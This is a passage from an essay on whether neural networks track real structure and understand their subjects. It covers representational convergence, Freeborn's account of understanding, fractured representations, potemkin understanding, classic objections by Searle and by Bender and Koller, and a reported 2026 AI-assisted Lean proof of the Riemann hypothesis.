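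These conditions guarantee that agents with different models can translate between their concepts, provided they make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose a person's concept $\Lambda$ is redundant, so that $\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$, and an AI system has a variable $M$ that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Once $M$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ vary independently, and so do $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$. Since $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are always equal, they can be independent only if neither varies. Fixing $M$ therefore fixes $\Lambda$, so the person's concept can be calculated from the system's variable. If both variables are natural, each determines the other.

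*Natural Latents* applies the same reasoning to changes of scientific theory. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, its natural latents over those parts will have counterparts in any new theory that explains how the parts are related. This is a more specific version of the structural realist's claim about what survives a change of theory.

The theorem does not show that trained networks contain natural latents. The paper gives only an informal reason to expect them: a system with limited capacity to store information will tend to keep the smallest summary that connects its inputs to what it predicts. A natural latent may also reflect how the data were produced rather than the subject being studied. Almost any patch of a slide from Radboud University Medical Center shows how staff stained it, and the staining explains much of the similarity in colour between patches.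 Two networks trained on those slides could easily share a concept of this staining, and their agreement would not be evidence about cancer.

### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are a better test than chatbots in one respect, because researchers can check their predictions against physical quantities. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others take text strings that encode molecules. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its internal representation resembled that of the best model. The string-based models resembled the position-based models more closely than vision models had resembled language models in earlier work.

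The match between strings and positions probably reflects something real, namely which atoms are bonded to which. But the strings already contain that information. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that the small molecules in this comparison were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the positions added little to what the strings contained.

Training data influenced the representations more than design did. A model called MACE, trained on small organic molecules, had different representations from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one with a very similar design. Many of these models learn from simulations instead of experiments, so they may share the simulations' errors, much as weather models can share the quirks of ERA5.

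Edamadaka and colleagues then gave a set of unfamiliar molecules to models trained on materials. The models' predictions got worse, but the models agreed more by measures of global similarity. Nearly all of them had collapsed onto much the same representation, which contained little information about the molecules. Agreement is therefore no substitute for testing accuracy. Edamadaka and colleagues recommend checking both, since a model that predicts well but resembles no other good model may have overfitted its training data.

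### What else the networks have in common

Shared training data are the most obvious rival explanation for agreement. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models agree more with text-embedding models (networks that turn text into lists of numbers for comparison) about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as the error of an average shrinks with more measurements. This suggests that the networks are estimating the same thing and that more data improve the estimates. But they may be estimating how people use a word in the kind of text that developers collect, and every network can learn the same errors about the world from that text.

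It is harder to tell whether networks agree because they share a design or because they perform well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in simple simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or pushing an object. Every predictor was a transformer of the same design, but each received its images through a different vision network. The predictors mostly became more alike during training when their vision networks were also transformers, but the one that used ResNet, an older type of vision network, stayed different. Li and colleagues attribute this to design, but the ResNet version was also much worse at most of the tasks. It succeeded at pushing the object 26% of the time, compared with 68–90% for the others. Huh and colleagues would expect a weak model to be different whatever its design, so the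 experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A third possibility is that networks agree because they share human ways of describing the world. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and what to write in the caption. Vision and language models might agree about broad categories such as birds and vehicles because these are real divisions in the world, or because people sort their pictures and sentences that way. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware.

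Measuring similarity more precisely won't settle whether agreement between networks is evidence about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on how activations vary together can't solve the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what a representation is about. Suppose a network groups pictures of huskies with pictures of other dogs in snow. It may represent huskies and sometimes make mistakes, or it may correctly represent "husky or snow". If a second network groups the pictures in the same way, both readings remain possible for both networks. Pictures of huskies on grass would help decide between the readings, so long as researchers also check what each network does with those pictures.

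Brains seem to offer a more independent comparison, since they are built differently from networks and learn partly through the senses. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Most of these studies fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain activity of people who were reading, listening or watching, and several found that larger models predicted that activity better. But Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed once they accounted for the number of dimensions. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem with CKA.

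Agreement with brains would be most useful for ruling out quirks of network design as the reason networks agree. It would be much less useful for ruling out shared human descriptions as the reason, because language models learn from text that people wrote. A model could resemble a human brain because it learned how people think about the world, including their mistakes.

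## What tracking structure would mean for machine understanding

Even if researchers proved that a network tracks the structure of its target, people would still disagree about whether it understands the target. Freeborn describes two common reactions to deep learning. Some people think a network must understand something to do so well, while others think it couldn't fail so badly if it understood anything. His definition of understanding leaves room for both reactions.

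### Freeborn's account

Freeborn treats understanding as something that an agent has of one property of one target, such as the shape of Mars's orbit. The agent can be a person, a machine or an organisation. It understands the property if it meets four conditions:

- Part of the agent works as an adequate model of the target. The model may distort other things, as long as it predicts this property well enough for the agent's purposes.
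- The model tracks the property without memorising examples.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. For a network, these include the steps that turn the world into input numbers and the steps that turn output numbers into claims about the world.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The definition doesn't require consciousness, language or knowledge of causes, so a network that tracks the relevant structure meets nearly all of its requirements. Freeborn also allows for degrees of understanding. Tycho Brahe, who could only interpolate between his observations of Mars, understood its motion a little. Kepler understood it better, and Newton better still. By this standard, the networks that Liu and colleagues called Keplerian understand orbits to some degree, but not gravity.

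The agent must derive the property itself. If a researcher later trains a probe to read a property from the network's activations, the network contains the information but hasn't derived the property. Bridge principles count as part of the agent only if its designers fix them in advance and the system runs them automatically. Freeborn therefore usually attributes understanding to the whole working system rather than to the network alone.

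To check that a system isn't just memorising, he proposes changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the prediction stays the same:

$$\hat p(S,\omega) \approx \hat p(S,\pi(\omega))$$

Here $S$ is the system, $\omega$ is a situation, $\pi(\omega)$ is the same situation after the irrelevant change, and $\hat p$ is the prediction. For the breast cancer network, staining the same tissue differently would be an irrelevant change, and a network that relied on the staining would fail.

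This robustness test is one-sided, because a system that always gives the same answer passes it. The co-folding models that Masters and colleagues tested were too stable, since they kept placing the ligand in a pocket that mutations had spoiled. Freeborn presents robustness only as a necessary condition, and his requirement that the model track the property should exclude such cases. But a test for tracking also has to include changes that should alter the answer.

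Freeborn's other test is compression. A learner has found a regularity only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L(D)$ is the number of bits needed to list the data, $L(H)$ the number needed to state a hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to fill in what the hypothesis leaves out. This is Dennett's test for real patterns, applied to a learner. The addition table modulo 113 has 12,769 answers, which take about 87,000 bits to list. The rule "add, then keep the remainder" is far shorter and leaves nothing out.

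The test is harder to apply to a network. Freeborn trained a transformer on 60% of this table, and its design implies more than 400,000 weights, or over thirty for every entry in the table. Judged by raw size, it doesn't compress the table at all. He therefore uses a system's "effective" description length, which shouldn't keep growing with the number of examples. The transformer passes because a few simple waves account for most of the pattern in its scores. But somebody had to find that short description, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

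### A network that learns a doughnut

Freeborn works through four examples, including Othello and modular addition. The simplest is a doughnut-shaped surface, which he describes with the function

$$F(x,y,z) = \left(2-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}\right)^2 + z^2 - 0.49$$

$F$ is negative inside the dough, zero on the surface and positive everywhere else. It is −0.49 at (2, 0, 0), in the middle of the dough, and 3.51 at (0, 0, 0), in the middle of the hole. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers to output $F$ at 262,144 points on a grid. A separate program then found where the network's output was zero and built a surface from small triangles there.

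The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of triangles determines how many holes a closed surface has. The result is 2 for a surface without holes, such as a sphere, and each hole lowers it by 2. The result for the network's surface was 0, so the surface had exactly one hole, though the training data included no mention of holes.

Freeborn concludes that the system has a structural understanding of the hole. The network's function is an adequate model, and the network has only one adjustable number for every 58 training points. The inputs stand for positions and the outputs for values of $F$. He compares this to the tacit understanding of a physicist who catches a ball without solving equations.

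The derivation is the weak point, because the network only outputs $F$ at one point at a time, and other programs build the surface and count its holes. Freeborn describes these programs as part of the agent in one place and as an investigator's tools in another. If they are tools, the network fails his requirement that the agent derive the property. Reproducing the hole also adds little to learning the surface, because nearly any accurate copy would have it. The network clearly learned the shape, but whether the agent understands that the shape has a hole depends on whether the other programs count as part of the agent.

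### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn compares such cases with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which scientists derive a phenomenon from something more basic, express it in symbols others can inspect, and explain many phenomena with a few principles. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often have real understanding but typically fall short of this ideal in all three respects.

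Neural networks rarely derive anything from a more basic theory. Training rewards a network for fitting the data, which it can often do by joining many pieces that each work in one region.

Their symbols also tend not to match the natural variables of the subject. Freeborn imagines an inventor who offers Emperor Rudolf II a mechanical neural network for predicting Mars's position. Freeborn built two versions and fitted them to some of Brahe's observations. One draws curves of Mars's position in the sky against the date. The other adjusts the parameters of an elliptical orbit and calculates the position from them. Both predicted with some success, but only the elliptical version could recover the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how stretched it is. It found 0.096, close to the modern 0.093, and a period of 687 days. Freeborn acknowledges that he supplied the ellipse himself, so the result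 shows how much the right variables help, but not that a network would find them.

Finally, networks unify little. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the others. An addition network that has only memorised answers fits this description, because a correct answer to 55 + 71 is no reason to expect a correct answer to 20 + 30. Once the network has learned the rule, all its answers come from the same calculation, so each is evidence for the rest.

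Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because many settings of the weights produce them and training often reaches one before it finds anything more unified. Once the loss is low, training does little to reorganise the network. The addition network moved beyond a patchwork partly because its training penalised large weights. This explanation is plausible, but a hypothesis about what "typically" happens is hard to test with four small examples, especially since the networks did well in most of them. Freeborn also admits that much human understanding is tacit and piecemeal.

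### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for fractured understanding. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images. A small network drew each image by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its colour. Users chose the images they liked, and the site produced altered copies of the networks behind them.

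Kumar and colleagues arranged the bred skull network's units in layers, gave a second network the same layout with random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look identical. Because the only input is a position, each unit's activity over all inputs also forms a picture, and these pictures show how each network builds its skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and stays, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's internal pictures are jumbled, and symmetry appears only at the output.

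Changing a single weight also has different effects in the two networks. In the bred network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas in the trained network every such change distorts the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter". They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", which split one concept into disconnected pieces and tie together things that should be separate.

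No test of outputs can distinguish these networks, because they produce the same output for every input. If understanding is just the ability to predict, they understand the skull equally well, but if it also requires a compact model, the bred network understands it better. The difference would matter in practice if the networks had to learn something new, such as how to draw the same skull with its mouth open.

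The comparison favours the bred network, however. Picbreeder's users chose among copies with altered weights, so lineages that still produced sensible pictures when altered had an advantage. The trained network had to draw only one picture and gained nothing from being easy to modify. Language models train on very varied text, which may lead them to reuse what they learn. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such failures can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain inside. They could be right, but showing it would require research on the insides of large models.

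### Levels of understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reviewed research of that kind. They start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels according to what a model connects:

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
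| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages and to the colon in ":)" |
| State of the world | Things that are related in fact | A link from Michael Jordan to basketball, or the changing board inside Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | The circles for modular addition |

On both accounts, Othello-GPT and the addition network have understanding. But Freeborn asks how well an agent understands a property, while Beckmann and Queloz ask what sort of mechanism produces an answer. Beckmann and Queloz also move more quickly from understanding language to understanding the world. Freeborn wants to establish first that a language model understands language, and then separately that this gives it an understanding of what language describes. His caution seems right, because a link between "Marie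 Curie" and "physicist" may reflect a fact about Curie or only how people write about her.

Beckmann and Queloz reach a conclusion much like Freeborn's. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that work in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate the sum at roughly 92, another to compute its last two digits, 95, and a third to compute its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. In other cases the mechanisms conflict. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. Models are therefore more likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions.

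People make the same mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that a language model's success doesn't justify the trust we would give a person who succeeded equally, because the success doesn't show which mechanisms produced it.

The mixture may be easier to separate than Kumar and colleagues fear. Jack Merullo and colleagues looked for weights that matter a lot on a few inputs but very little on average. When they removed these weights from a model, it became worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically.

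### Evidence of uneven competence

People usually judge understanding with a few well-chosen questions. Someone who can define a haiku correctly can normally recognise one and write one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference works because people misunderstand haikus in only a limited number of ways, which a good question can rule out. If language models can misunderstand in other ways, they can answer the same questions correctly without understanding.

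Mancoridis and colleagues define this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels each possible statement or example as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no human with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its $f$ matches $f^*$ on the keystone but not everywhere. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

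"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and just as often when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly recognised that they didn't rhyme.

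This is good evidence that exam results mean less for those models than for people. But under the formal definition, a single wrong answer shows that a model has the wrong interpretation, even though people who know exactly what a haiku is still miscount syllables. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best averaged 85.8% on this measure.

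The lower figure is partly due to requiring 16 correct answers out of 16. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would manage that only 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster in certain questions, as one would expect from a patchwork with a few bad patches.

The exam is less informative about how models compare with people. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and kept only those that at least three out of four people solved in the original version. Even so, people averaged 90.8% on the original versions, below the best models' score on a single try. There is no human score for 16 correct answers in a row. Also, 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, and someone who miscounts mugs in a picture may still understand counting.

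### What would survive proof that a network tracks structure

Some critics would deny that a network understands even if it were perfectly consistent and tracked the structure of its target. They require something more, such as a grasp of reasons or causes, contact with the things words refer to, or being alive.

If machine understanding requires grasping causes, then a network must track a particular kind of structure. Freeborn mentions, but doesn't develop, a stronger, causal form of understanding that would require a network's model to predict what happens when someone intervenes. A network would meet this requirement if it tracked causal structure, but not if it tracked only correlations. Understanding reasons may require more than tracking causal structure. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why a thing is true can explain it and draw the right conclusion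 in similar cases. A network such as AlphaFold2 doesn't explain anything. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that people usually give a predictive model its problem and its way of representing the data, and that it need not form explanatory hypotheses or revise its concepts. But explaining, forming hypotheses and revising concepts are also abilities, and another system could have them.

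Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. When the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller put the same request to GPT-2, and its answers were useless.

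Current language models can give sensible advice about bears, so weak performance no longer supports this argument. The argument now rests on the claim that the network has learned only about text. Proof that the network tracks bears and sticks, not just the structure of text, would refute that claim, at least if tracking is the connection that meaning requires. Many models now also learn from images, so the premise that a model learns only from text doesn't apply to them.

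John Searle's 1980 argument is different because he assumes perfect performance from the start. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, and Freeborn's definition allows the whole room to be the agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

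Proof that a network tracks structure would not refute the Chinese room argument, because the man could blindly follow a rule book that contained an excellent model of everything the messages are about. Such a proof should still weaken the intuition behind the argument, since it is easier to deny understanding to a book that merely pairs questions with answers than to one that models the world. The man's ignorance may also be no more relevant to whether the whole system understands than a single neuron's ignorance is to whether a person does.

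Chirimuuta thinks that only living systems have minds. In her view of abstraction, a computational model leaves out most of what living neurons do, so nobody is entitled to assume that the computation alone makes the mind. This objection, too, would stand even if an AI system's mathematics tracked real structure, because she considers matching structure insufficient. Her argument supports the claim that computation may not be enough much better than it supports the claim that life is necessary.

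Searle and Chirimuuta are mainly concerned with whether a system has a mind at all, while Freeborn defines understanding as a capacity. In people, the conscious sense of understanding doesn't always match the capacity. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to explain how the devices work, so many had felt that they understood more than they did. A conscious sense of grasping something is therefore poor evidence of the capacity, and inferring conscious grasp from the capacity may be unreliable too. Experiments can show how much understanding a network has if the word means the capacity. If it means conscious grasp, one would first need to know whether networks are conscious, which evidence about structure doesn't settle.

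A system might seem to understand without tracking structure. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would perform perfectly, but few people would say it understands, and neither Freeborn nor Beckmann and Queloz would. Someone who understands a false theory, such as the caloric theory of heat, tracks the structure of the theory rather than the structure of heat.

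### Whether a proof shows understanding

Failure to perform at the highest level is no longer a reason to doubt machine understanding. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Kelly and colleagues also mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous problems in mathematics.

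Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. As Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains, Lean checks that each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. A proof can still pass if it proves the wrong statement, so people also had to check what it proves. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes four checks:

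1. The proof uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the whole library.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that nothing in the code had changed the statement.
4. Several independently written checkers examined an exported copy of 61.6 gigabytes, in case Lean itself had a fault.

On Freeborn's account, this is strong evidence of understanding. Claude can't have memorised a proof that nobody had, and the hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, so no list of examples would have been enough. A system with no grasp of the mathematics would be very unlikely to find the missing step. But the agent that derived the result may be Alpöge and Claude together, and the proof doesn't show how much of the model each of them held.

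Beckmann and Queloz would want to know which mechanisms produced the suggestion, which a finished proof doesn't reveal. They distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which training has fixed, from "fluid" understanding, which finds a new principle when a problem requires one. A new step in a new proof suggests the fluid kind. Their worry about trust hardly matters here, because mathematicians can rely on the checkers without trusting Claude.

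Mancoridis and colleagues' argument still applies. We can infer that a person who found the crucial step in such a proof understands simpler facts about primes, but only because people with the first ability generally have the second. A language model may have one without the other, so each ability needs its own test.

People who think understanding requires a grasp of reasons can point out that a proof may show that something is true without making clear why. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. Claude would come closer to meeting the requirement if it could say which ideas make the proof work, what would fail without them, and where else they apply. Mathematicians could test its explanation by trying to use it to prove something new.

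The demand for contact with things is harder to apply to mathematics, since prime numbers can't be seen or touched. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn what a programming language means from code paired with tests of what it does. Lean can give similar feedback by accepting or rejecting each attempted proof step.

Searle's argument and Chirimuuta's objection are both unaffected. Lean can check all 17 million lines by applying formal rules, and hardly anyone thinks that Lean understands prime numbers. Searle could say that Claude also applies formal rules without understanding, although finding a proof takes far more than checking one. Chirimuuta's objection doesn't depend on how well machines perform.
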